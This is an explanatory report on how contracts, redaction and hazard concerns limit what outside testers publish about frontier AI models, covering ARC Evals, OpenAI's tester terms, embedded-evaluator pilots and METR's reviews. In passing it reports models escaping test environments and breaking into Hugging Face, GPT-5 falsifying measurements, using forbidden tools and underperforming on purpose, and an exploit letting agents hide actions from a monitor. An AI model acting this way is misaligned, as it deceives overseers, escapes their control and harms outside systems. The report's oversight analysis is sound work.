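# Restrictions on publishing outside researchers' findings about dangerously capable AI models

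## What outside researchers find, and why some of it is withheld

When an AI company builds a new model, outside researchers often test it for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in its safeguards. They frequently publish less than they find. A contract, a government or the rules of the programme that gave them access may prevent them from publishing, and sometimes they withhold a detail because they think it would help someone do harm. This matters because legislators, customers and other scientists learn about the risks of the most capable ("frontier") models largely from these testers and from the developers, and have to trust what they cannot check.

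An outside researcher is any person or body that tests a model without working for its developer. Some are specialist evaluators whom developers invite in, such as the non-profit METR, which began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Others are academics, rival companies, or individuals with an ordinary account and skill at getting round safeguards. Governments also test models, in the United States through CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that succeeded US AISI) and in Britain through UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute). In their joint report on OpenAI's model o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe testing a version of it and giving OpenAI their first findings before its public release. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days where they used to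 get weeks, often through a single shared connection with a usage cap. Such limits can reduce what testers find, even before anyone withholds anything.

A model counts as dangerously capable when its developer or a government judges that it can give serious help with cyberattacks, with biological or chemical weapons, or with harm on a similar scale. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that judgment usually involves structured tests in one domain, followed by analysis of the results. Much depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools or further training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Testers who do this poorly will miss abilities that an attacker would find. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) rates this failure as extremely likely in current tests, but notes that testers can compensate with things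 attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. In the United States, part of the standard is secret. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) mentions a classified cyber benchmark, under Executive Order 14409, for deciding what counts as a "covered frontier model".

### The layers of a finding

Suppose an outside team asks a model to carry out ten simulated attacks on a practice network, and the model completes six. That finding has at least five parts, and the team can publish or withhold each one separately.

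| Layer | In the example | What a reader learns | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model can break into some networks without human help | That a danger exists, though not how great it is | A reason to try |
| Score | 6 of 10 | How the model compares with others on the same test | A hint about which model to choose |
| Test design | The ten tasks, the network's defences, the time allowed, the rule for success | Whether the score supports the conclusion, and how to test another model | A list of attacks that experts take seriously |
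| Elicitation method | Prompts, tools, number of attempts, any further training | Whether six is near the model's best, and how to repeat the result | A recipe for the same performance |
| Working details | Full transcripts, attack code, the prompts that defeated the safeguards | Whether each of the six successes was real | Material to use as it stands |

The danger of publishing increases down the table, but the value for checking does not increase at the same pace. A score alone is little help. If the ten attacks are a random sample from some wider class, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 31% to 83% (a 95% confidence interval), and a reader who sees only "60%" cannot know that. Publishing the test design as well answers most of the obvious questions and adds a modest risk. Elicitation details are the first to pose a serious problem, because a description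 that lets a scientist repeat the result also lets a criminal repeat it.

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), supplied the standard vocabulary for this problem. It defines an information hazard as a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. In Bostrom's terms, attack code is a data hazard. A conclusion with no details can still be an idea hazard, since showing that something is possible may prompt a capable person to work on it. A test design made up entirely of long-published attacks can be an attention hazard, because an adversary has many possible ways to do damage to search through, and the experts' selection narrows that search. Publishing any layer of a finding therefore carries some risk. Withholding it does too, because, as Bostrom also notes, an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is worth having.

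Part of a finding may go unpublished for four reasons. An evaluator's contract may give the developer the right to review the draft, or stronger rights over it. The terms of a bounty programme or service can bind everyone who joins or opens an account, even though they never negotiated those terms. A government can order a tester or a developer to withhold something. Testers can also choose to withhold something themselves, and they can reverse that decision on their own, unlike someone bound by a contract or an order.

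### The case for withholding

Nearly everybody accepts that some accurate findings about a dangerous model should stay private, but people disagree about which ones. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a careful way to sort them, by asking whether a publication would help attackers more than defenders. How much it would help attackers depends first on what they already know or could discover themselves, and then on how many of them could understand the text and use it. The people who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not skilled enough to have discovered it.

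How much publication helps defenders depends heavily on whether a fix exists. For a software flaw, the vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Security researchers therefore customarily warn the vendor first and publish afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to the same building. Its author knew of no simple and complete remedy short of replacing the whole lock system. Knowledge of a pathogen for which nobody can make a vaccine is worse still. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably improves security less in AI than in software. Their claim covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of open science, so it can only be one input to a decision.

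The test separates the layers fairly well in the invented example. If the six attacks use techniques taught in any network security course, even the transcripts add little. If one of them strings together steps nobody had published, on a model anyone can rent, and the developer can't block it, the transcript adds a lot and should stay private. It is much harder to think of a case where publishing the score alone would do comparable damage.

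Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Every research group can use this excuse, and if they all do, everything gets published. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Developers may also withhold findings for commercial or reputational reasons while citing security. Bostrom distinguishes the enemy hazard, where information strengthens someone who means harm, from the competitiveness hazard, where it strengthens a business rival. He treats threats to a firm's intellectual property as a special case of the competitiveness hazard and lists embarrassment separately. A developer that removes the prompts from an evaluator's report may be keeping them from criminals or from a competitor, and one that removes the score may only fear bad press.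 "Removed for security reasons" could describe any of these cases, and outsiders cannot tell which applies. A useful test is who would gain from reading the missing material. If the answer is a competitor or a journalist, the developer may still have a legitimate interest in secrecy, but it should not present that interest as a safety concern.

### The case for publishing

Publishing findings about dangerous models helps people respond to the dangers and correct mistakes. A bank deciding whether to let an AI agent into its network needs to know what the agent did in tests. A legislator needs to know whether a model called "dangerous" attacked defended networks or undefended ones. A rival developer may have the same weakness in its own model and could fix it quickly if it knew. Other scientists can find errors if they have the method. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark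 evaluations?* (2025) examined three of the most detailed developer reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked which parts of the method for chemical and biological tests each one included or left out.

The best-known finding about GPT-4 looks different once readers know how the test was set up. In 2023 newspapers reported that the model, stuck at a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites), had got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to help it by pretending to have poor eyesight. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* later went through the six-page test document. Testers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had given GPT-4 the details of a debit card with a balance of $250, and its initial task was to get a human to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a service that solves such puzzles.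 The testers, rather than the model, had therefore come up with the idea of recruiting a person. The commentary is hostile to ARC, but the set-up matters even to readers who don't share that hostility. ARC had not hidden the document, which was available as a linked file, but very few people seem to have opened it.

The problem is worse for models that the public cannot use. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science* in August 2026, Thorsten Holz argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. His example is the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting this, but says that nobody outside those labs had a way to discover, reproduce or verify it. The claim about discovery is slightly too strong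 for at least one of the incidents. Tech Policy Press recounts that the AI platform Hugging Face detected and contained an intrusion by a system that used OpenAI's models five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Hugging Face still needed OpenAI to learn that a safety test had caused it.

### ARC Evals, Auto-GPT and the argument of 2023

Events in 2023 gave both cases an early test. That March, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a safety document, called a system card, that described tests by ARC. The testers had asked whether a program built around GPT-4, running on a cloud service with a little money and an account for calling a language model, could earn more money and set up copies of itself. ARC published its own account, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), on 17 March. Thirteen days later Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small games and software company,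 released an open-source program called Auto-GPT. Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?* explains that the program breaks a user's goal into subtasks and has OpenAI's models work through them. Richards told ARC Evals in writing that the system card's description of ARC's tests had inspired him.

In *Managing risks of our own work*, ARC Evals (2023) reported that its own safety test had helped to start Auto-GPT, a capability project, and conceded that the risk of advancing agents was "not merely hypothetical". It thought that something like Auto-GPT would probably have appeared soon anyway, and pointed to LangChain, a toolkit for building on language models that had been developed earlier and independently. That belief is reasonable, but using it to justify publishing comes very close to the excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe reject. Richards took only an idea from the system card and wrote the program himself,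 so a rule that withheld only code and transcripts would not have stopped him.

In August 2023 ARC Evals published a fuller study, in which it gave agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude twelve tasks, from looking things up on Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign. It left out the complete transcripts and the more detailed accounts of what the agents did well and badly. ARC Evals wrote that its best guess was that a more complete publication would have lowered risk overall, and that most of the relevant people would have approved of one. It still withheld the material because some people who had reviewed the draft for risks had significant concerns, there had been little public discussion, and its own analysis was at an early stage. Researchers could ask for the unpublished material, and ARC Evals shared some of it with AI labs and policymakers.

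The redaction did not keep a competent outsider from building an equivalent agent. In *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* (2023), the programmer Thomas Broadley describes writing his own agent on top of GPT-4, which he ran on his laptop after spending perhaps two or three hours on the prompt. It completed every task that ARC's agents had completed, and it also created a Bitcoin wallet, which theirs had not. It did worse than they had on only one task, where an ARC agent had partly succeeded. Broadley did not attempt the last three tasks, which he expected his agent to fail. The published part of ARC's report was therefore detailed enough for an outsider to check.

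Broadley's replication shows only that skilled programmers did not need the redacted pages. The redaction may still have stopped the people to worry about, who could follow instructions but could not work them out themselves. Two master's students at Brown University concluded in 2019 that such withholding was pointless, after they rebuilt GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI was holding back for fear of misuse. But neither replication tested whether less skilled people could do the same. Broadley hesitated to release his code because he did not want to advance the frontier of agents by accident, though he thought it used only techniques available elsewhere. He later made the agent public through METR.

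The fullest argument for openness came from Paul Christiano, who helped start ARC Evals and became head of AI safety at US AISI in 2024. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) defends publishing tasks, results, qualitative strengths and weaknesses, and even small improvements in agent design where these are hard to separate from the results. His main premise is that underestimating AI systems is a leading source of danger. He argues that developers who think a model is weak will not pay to secure it against theft, and that governments react to capabilities they know about. Even a careful lab can fail if it wrongly believes, for example, that its model cannot tell a test from real use. He guesses that realistic gains in understanding could cut risk by tens of percent.

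The downside of sharing is faster progress, but Christiano gives reasons to think the harm is small. People who build language models already know roughly what the models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. Faster progress now also uses up easy improvements that would otherwise come later. He estimates that speeding up progress by one day through better agents slows later progress by about half a day. He also estimates that a day later, when systems are powerful and people are working hard on their risks, is worth about two days now. On those figures the gain and loss are equal (0.5 × 2 = 1), and if later days are worth more than double, as he suspects, the acceleration is a net benefit. However, he would accept anything from 0 to 0.9 for the half, and at 0 no later slowdown offsets the acceleration. He calls his overall estimate, that the benefits of sharing are five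 to ten times the harms, a wild guess, and nobody has measured any of these quantities.

He argues separately that better agents might be good in themselves, because people can read the steps of an agent assembled from language-model calls but cannot read the inside of one large trained system. The sharpest objection came from habryka, a commenter on the essay, who predicted that developers would train agents end to end on complicated tasks, leaving little for anyone to read. Developers have since moved a good way in that direction. The main case for sharing capability information does not depend on this argument, though. Habryka still thought sharing it was good overall, and another commenter, who was unsure about agents, thought the value of understanding was enough to justify it.

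Other replies dealt more directly with publication. One commenter asked what people would have tried anyway. Imitating ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT that a user had told to destroy humanity, in a controlled test before a model's release is plainly useful if somebody is about to build it regardless. Building a better version than any user would have attempted is less clearly useful, and testers cannot always tell in advance which they are doing. Another commenter feared that labs would compete for the best result on ARC's test to prove that they had the strongest model, and suggested publishing only the best performance on each task across all models. The response was that ARC Evals had published only the number of agents that completed each task, which similarly makes models harder to compare. A further worry was that secrecy might leave safety researchers ignorant while people building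 agents talked freely among themselves. Auto-GPT had already surprised many safety researchers.

Christiano says in a footnote that he is mostly concerned with AI systems taking control from people, and he does not discuss criminals who want instructions. His argument therefore supports publishing conclusions, scores, test designs and much of the elicitation method, but not a working safeguard bypass (a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block). Citing the essay in support of openness in general overstates his argument.

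### What has changed since 2023

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment et al., 2023), the paper on the August study, reports that the agents ARC Evals tested completed only the easiest of the twelve tasks. An attacker therefore had little to gain from watching these agents work, though the paper also warns that further training of the same models could produce much more competent ones.

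That reassurance no longer holds. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A transcript of a capable agent is more useful to an attacker than one of a clumsy agent, but a warning is also more useful to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe make the general point that higher stakes magnify both the benefits and the harms of disclosure. Stronger models therefore increase the harm from both publishing too much and withholding too much, without settling the argument for secrecy. Testing has also become hazardous. Axios reports that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing a safety test at the time.

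The other change is that outsiders cannot rerun the tests behind many of the findings that now matter most, even with the full report, because developers have not released the models or versions tested. Broadley could repeat ARC's work because anyone could pay to use GPT-4. Until a model is released, publishing the elicitation method helps honest readers less than it did in 2023. It also helps attackers less, since they have no access to the model either, unless the same method works on a model they can already use.

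## OpenAI's publication terms for outside testers

METR (then ARC Evals) later explained that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in its 2023 pilots entirely under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right or responsibility to share its findings with anyone outside the two companies, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would inform release decisions. Partly for this reason, METR does not want people to say that it "audited" either model.

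The agreement did not stop ARC from publishing its account of the GPT-4 tests, but ARC had no right to insist on publication. This matters much more when a tester's findings could delay a product than when they are reassuring or merely curious.

OpenAI has since published excerpts, which it calls illustrative, from its agreements with outside parties who assess models before release. They appear at the end of its post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (19 November 2025).

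### The contract excerpts

The post contains three excerpts, apparently from more than one agreement. Two call the tester a "Supplier" and could well come from the same contract. One of these covers research publications (the publication clause) and the other defines confidential information (the confidentiality clause). The third (the researcher clause) uses the terms "Researcher" and "Receiving Party" and has different names for nearly everything else, so it probably belongs to a separate agreement. The post does not specify which clauses applied to which testers, and a tester who signed one agreement may not have the exceptions in the other.

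Under the publication clause, a supplier may use its own work for research, academic publication or teaching on three conditions. The use must not be commercial. It must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information unless OpenAI has given express written permission beforehand. The supplier must also submit the work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". The supplier needs this approval for every text, even one that contains no confidential information.

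The publication clause also makes confidential OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and any work the supplier "created or discovered" by using them. For a model that OpenAI has not released, this covers every part of a finding, from the transcripts to the bare conclusion that the model is dangerous. The confidentiality clause is broader, because it lists the supplier's work product as confidential no matter which model it concerns. It also lists the terms of the agreement, so a supplier cannot freely tell its readers what it has agreed to about publication, except for wording that OpenAI has already made public.

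Whether a model is non-public depends on the date on which the supplier proposes to publish, which helps testers somewhat. If a supplier tests a model in June and OpenAI releases it in August, the model is no longer non-public for a paper that the supplier proposes to publish in September. However, the definition extends to "versions and snapshots", and developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. In the 2023 pilot, OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of GPT-4, but not the version that it finally released. Under the 2025 definition, ARC's results on those early versions would have remained confidential even after anyone could pay to use GPT-4. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Under this definition,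 a tester that wants to publish has good reason to save its most important runs for the launch candidate.

The researcher clause is more generous. The duty to keep a piece of information confidential ends two years after its disclosure, unless the information is a trade secret, in which case the duty lasts as long as it remains one. In American law, a trade secret is roughly information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. OpenAI could plausibly claim that an elicitation method qualifies, but less plausibly that a long-retired model's failure on a safety test does. Two years is also a long time in this field. At the rate METR measured in 2025, the length of tasks that agents can complete grows nearly elevenfold in that time, so a warning about the older model will be mainly of historical interest.

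The researcher clause also has an exception for published research. A non-commercial publication may include information that OpenAI has approved in writing or information that results from a version it has made generally available, so a researcher with results on a released version needs no approval. The publication clause has no such exception. OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute fit the researcher clause better than the publication clause. OpenAI wrote that evaluators may publish freely on deployed models that they test independently, but that results from before release are under non-disclosure agreements or need its prior approval. OpenAI also has the final say over its system cards, where many people first read about an outside tester's results.

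OpenAI says it reviews testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both grounds are reasonable, since a tester with deep access may not know which details would help a rival, and someone who has used a model for a few days can easily misunderstand it. But the publication clause does not limit refusals to these grounds. The published wording also sets no deadline for a reply, does not require OpenAI to give reasons and provides no appeal. Unpublished parts of the contracts may include some of these protections. Under the public wording, OpenAI could refuse a report because it was embarrassing, or never reply.

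OpenAI adds that it offers to pay all its assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This removes one source of pressure, but a tester who annoys the company may still lose access to the next model. That is probably the greater worry for an organisation whose work is testing new models.

### How the wording applies to three results

Suppose first that the model in the earlier invented example, which completed six of ten simulated attacks, is on general release. The researcher clause lets the tester publish the score in a non-commercial paper without asking anyone. Under the publication clause, the tester needs written approval, and if the contract also contains the confidentiality clause, the score is confidential too. Someone with an ordinary account is freer to publish than a supplier under the publication clause, because they have agreed only to OpenAI's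 terms of service and any bounty agreement they joined. If anyone can download a model, the tester may need no relationship with its developer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as partnerships, and those of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement".

Now suppose that the six successes came from a version without safeguards, which OpenAI never releases. This is realistic, because OpenAI gave cybersecurity and biosafety testers versions of GPT-5 with and without its safety mitigations, and let subject-matter experts use a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. Suppose also that the released version refuses most of the requests and completes only two attacks. Two out of ten is what an ordinary user can get from the model, while six out of ten is closer to what an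 attacker could get by defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. Legislators worried about catastrophe need the second figure more. But the version without safeguards remains non-public even after the safeguarded one is released, so neither clause lets the tester publish the six without OpenAI's approval, although under the researcher clause the duty might lapse after two years. A tester who published only the two would mislead readers, even though the figure was accurate. OpenAI does disclose some of this work, and it included the experts' probing of the helpful-only model in its system cards.

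The last example is a model that OpenAI tests and then decides not to release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The terms for any outside testers of that model are unknown, so the following is inferred from the 2025 wording. Under the publication clause, a tester's results would stay confidential for as long as OpenAI withheld the model, whatever publication date the tester proposed. Under the researcher clause, they would stay confidential for two years, or longer if OpenAI could call them a trade secret.

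The terms perversely give OpenAI longer control over what testers may publish about models that behave worse in tests, because it is less likely to release those models. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so unreleased models can do harm, which weakens the argument that the public has less need to know about a model it cannot use. A model that OpenAI offers only to selected customers also seems to count as non-public, because the definition depends on release to the general public.

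### What review has changed in practice

Evaluators have disclosed some of the changes that resulted from OpenAI's review of their reports. METR published its report on GPT-5 in August 2025 with redactions, which METR's Lucas Sato later listed in a public comment. They covered details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers have to take that on trust, and the extracts from the model's reasoning may have been what a sceptic would need to test those conclusions. Still, knowing what kind of material is missing helps readers ask sensible questions about it.

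OpenAI requested a smaller but more revealing change to METR (2025), a report on its safety testing of gpt-oss. These are two models, released in 2025, whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, OpenAI deliberately trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see how dangerous a criminal could make the models, and asked METR and other outside reviewers to criticise the method. METR recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for classifying dangerous abilities. In discussing how OpenAI had followed up, METR referred to differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers pre-release drafts confidential. METR removed it, disclosed the removal, and reported that its conclusions had not changed.

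That comparison seems unlikely to have helped an attacker, but it could have helped readers judge how OpenAI responds to criticism. The request may still have been fair, since companies will show reviewers fewer drafts if the reviewers describe them in public. But it protected ordinary business confidentiality and had no obvious connection to safety. The review also did not remove everything uncomfortable. Readers can still work out from a count in METR's report that OpenAI implemented five of six high-urgency recommendations, but only eight of 17 overall.

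Other testers have published unflattering results. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes pre-release tests of whether the model would deceive people. GPT-5 submitted falsified measurements to auditors, broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and deliberately did badly in some tests to avoid losing abilities, though it was deceptive less often than o3. OpenAI cites an Apollo report on o1 and reports on GPT-5 by METR and the security-testing company Irregular as work published after its review.

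No tester is publicly known to have had a whole report refused. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI uses its power moderately, because only the reports it approved can be counted. A tester whose report was refused might also be unable to describe the contract that allowed the refusal. Testers may also soften a draft before any company sees it, so findings can be held back without a refusal. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers several developers, METR admits that it sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim.

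METR accepted stricter terms than these for a pilot in the summer of 2026. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. Unlike in some earlier work, the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

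OpenAI had a good reason to keep the exploits secret while they still worked. It says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, and readers of the summary can't. The ban on disclosing redactions is harder to defend. Bostrom warns that hiding a secret can alert people to its value, but this barely applies here because everybody already knew that a much longer report existed. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

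### The embedded-evaluator pledges and their terms

In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise its arrangements for outside testing after two tests went wrong. In one, run by UK AISI, agents took unsanctioned actions on the real internet. In the other, run by Irregular, a model broke into a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) undertook to review how it agrees the scope of a test, when it allows internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, credentials, monitoring and incident reporting. The public learned of both incidents, partly through OpenAI's own post and partly through an account by UK AISI. But OpenAI did not list a right to publish among the topics for review, and none of its promises would require it to let a tester publish such an account.

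The September pledges were more ambitious. Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company on its own systems with an employee's access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to do the same. As reported, both pledges concerned access, which does not imply a right to publish. If anything, the two are in tension, because an employee who can read everything normally has to keep it confidential, and a company that opens its internal systems to an outsider will want similar protection.

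OpenAI addressed publication ten days later, in seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles include time to fix problems before publication. This resembles coordinated disclosure, the security researchers' custom of warning the vendor first. Under that custom, researchers can publish after an agreed deadline even if the vendor has done nothing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, includes a protocol on "publication and responsible disclosure periods". A fixed deadline after which assessors could publish, even if the problems remained unfixed, would improve on the 2025 clause.

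The November announcement named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some of what it learns. Apollo and Transluce have described their publication terms in more detail, Apollo in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes and Transluce in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares their terms with those of the summer pilot.

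| | METR and Redwood, July to August 2026 | Apollo Research, four months from late 2026 | Transluce, six weeks from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A broad summary | Two reports, with methods, conclusions and limitations | One report, under Transluce's editorial control |
| What OpenAI may do | Redact sensitive information | Request redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
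| What testers may tell readers about redactions | Nothing independently | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from refusing publication merely because a finding looks bad. The published 2025 clause has no such limit. The limit may be hard to enforce, because most unfavourable passages about an unreleased system will contain something confidential, and OpenAI can object to that instead. Apollo's right to describe the effect of a redaction is therefore at least as important. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the pilot. Readers may still not see the evidence, but they can learn that it exists and how much the conclusion depends on it. A supplier under the 2025 confidentiality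 clause could not disclose the clause's terms.

Transluce agreed not to publish results related to OpenAI's internal-only models, although its staff will have access to at least one. Its public report will cover only models that OpenAI has released. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about redactions. This is better than leaving the findings with the team whose work Transluce is assessing, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, even though Transluce calls it an independent oversight committee. Legislators, customers and rival scientists will not see the unpublished findings, so Holz's complaint that outsiders cannot verify the most important findings applies fully here.

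Under a separate rule, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is partly sensible, since employees misremember things and speak loosely, but it also means that an employee's warning can direct Apollo's work without appearing in its report. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in the same report that employees tell an assessor what it is missing. An employee with a serious concern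 about OpenAI is unlikely to raise it on these terms.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI should not have the final say over much of what assessors investigate, or set different terms for each of them. In many cases the company approves the individual assessors, and it can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. These complaints are mostly about access, but limits on access also limit what assessors can publish. OpenAI replied, through Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined.

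### Evaluators' standards and other developers

OpenAI is right that the practice is new, but evaluators have begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes one, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If evaluators disclosed their conditions in a common format, readers could compare a report from OpenAI with one from another company and notice when an evaluator had accepted worse terms than usual. A common format would not oblige developers to agree to anything. Evaluators could gain some bargaining power if they all refused terms below the minimum, provided that developers could not find other testers who would accept those terms.

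Other developers' contract wording is harder to find in public, so the best comparison is with what testers have been able to publish. METR (2026) reported in March that it had adversarially tested Anthropic's system for monitoring agents, much like the summer pilot at OpenAI, and it published more detailed findings in May. One of its researchers, David Rein, concluded that agents at Anthropic were sometimes in a position to set up a "rogue internal deployment" if given information about the monitoring that models usually find hard to guess. This specific and unwelcome finding about a system nobody outside Anthropic can inspect reached the public with its main qualification. One exercise at each company cannot show which has the better contract, and the OpenAI pilot may have found flaws that were more dangerous to describe.

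METR has also obtained a weaker form of review than the one in OpenAI's publication clause. It sent the companies in its *Frontier Risk Report* a draft of the public version one week before the planned publication date, and described this as "a notice rather than a request for approval".

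## METR's redacted reports on four AI companies

Three of METR's publications from 2025 and 2026 rest partly on evidence that readers cannot see: a review of a risk report by Anthropic; a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI; and an investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In each case a company could keep material out of the published text, but the companies' powers to do so differed, and METR could tell readers much more about some omissions than others.

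### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), released on 28 October 2025, concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer posed a very low but not fully negligible "sabotage risk". Anthropic uses this term for the danger that a model will act on its own, against its developers' intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

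METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the cuts Anthropic made to its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which METR read in full. A small METR team received a draft on 20 August, along with the proposed redactions and the wording that would replace them. Anthropic also shared an internal review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, answered METR's questions in writing and in calls, and asked METR to comment publicly on both the report's argument and the cuts. Anthropic has since published more editions under similar names, which METR reviewed on different terms.

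Anthropic decided what to redact, and METR assessed how much was missing and of what kind, whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons, and whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's. METR also assessed whether any redactions affected its own disagreements with the report.

The cuts were small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers have some assurance that the rest of the text is intact. Anthropic's general reasons were to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons applied to the missing material, and thought that disclosing it would do little for transparency or safety,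 or would even do harm.

METR said that only two of the redactions were material to its assessment, in which it agreed with Anthropic, and it still thought Anthropic was right to make them. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" Anthropic had used to train Opus 4, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The other was details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this material, and readers of the final report can see that METR received it, but not what it contained.

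Most of the evidence for the argument about Opus 4 is public, so readers can check much of it. For Opus 4.1, METR says its agreement rests on redacted information, so readers have to trust METR that the information supports the conclusion. METR in turn had to trust Anthropic's compute estimate, which it could not directly verify.

METR also sent its own text to Anthropic before publication, because the two had signed a mutual non-disclosure agreement. Later reviews included the same step, but on different terms.

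| | Pilot report on Opus 4 and 4.1 (review of October 2025) | Report on Opus 4.6 (review of March 2026) | Section on automated research (review of May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in Anthropic's text | Small cuts, marked in place, with two general reasons | Five, each with its own footnote and reason | None for METR to assess |
| Anthropic's power over METR's review | A check for leaks, by informal understanding | Redaction, and a general right of veto | Redaction, and a general right of veto |
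| What changed in METR's review | Nothing | METR reworded one minor point | Nothing |

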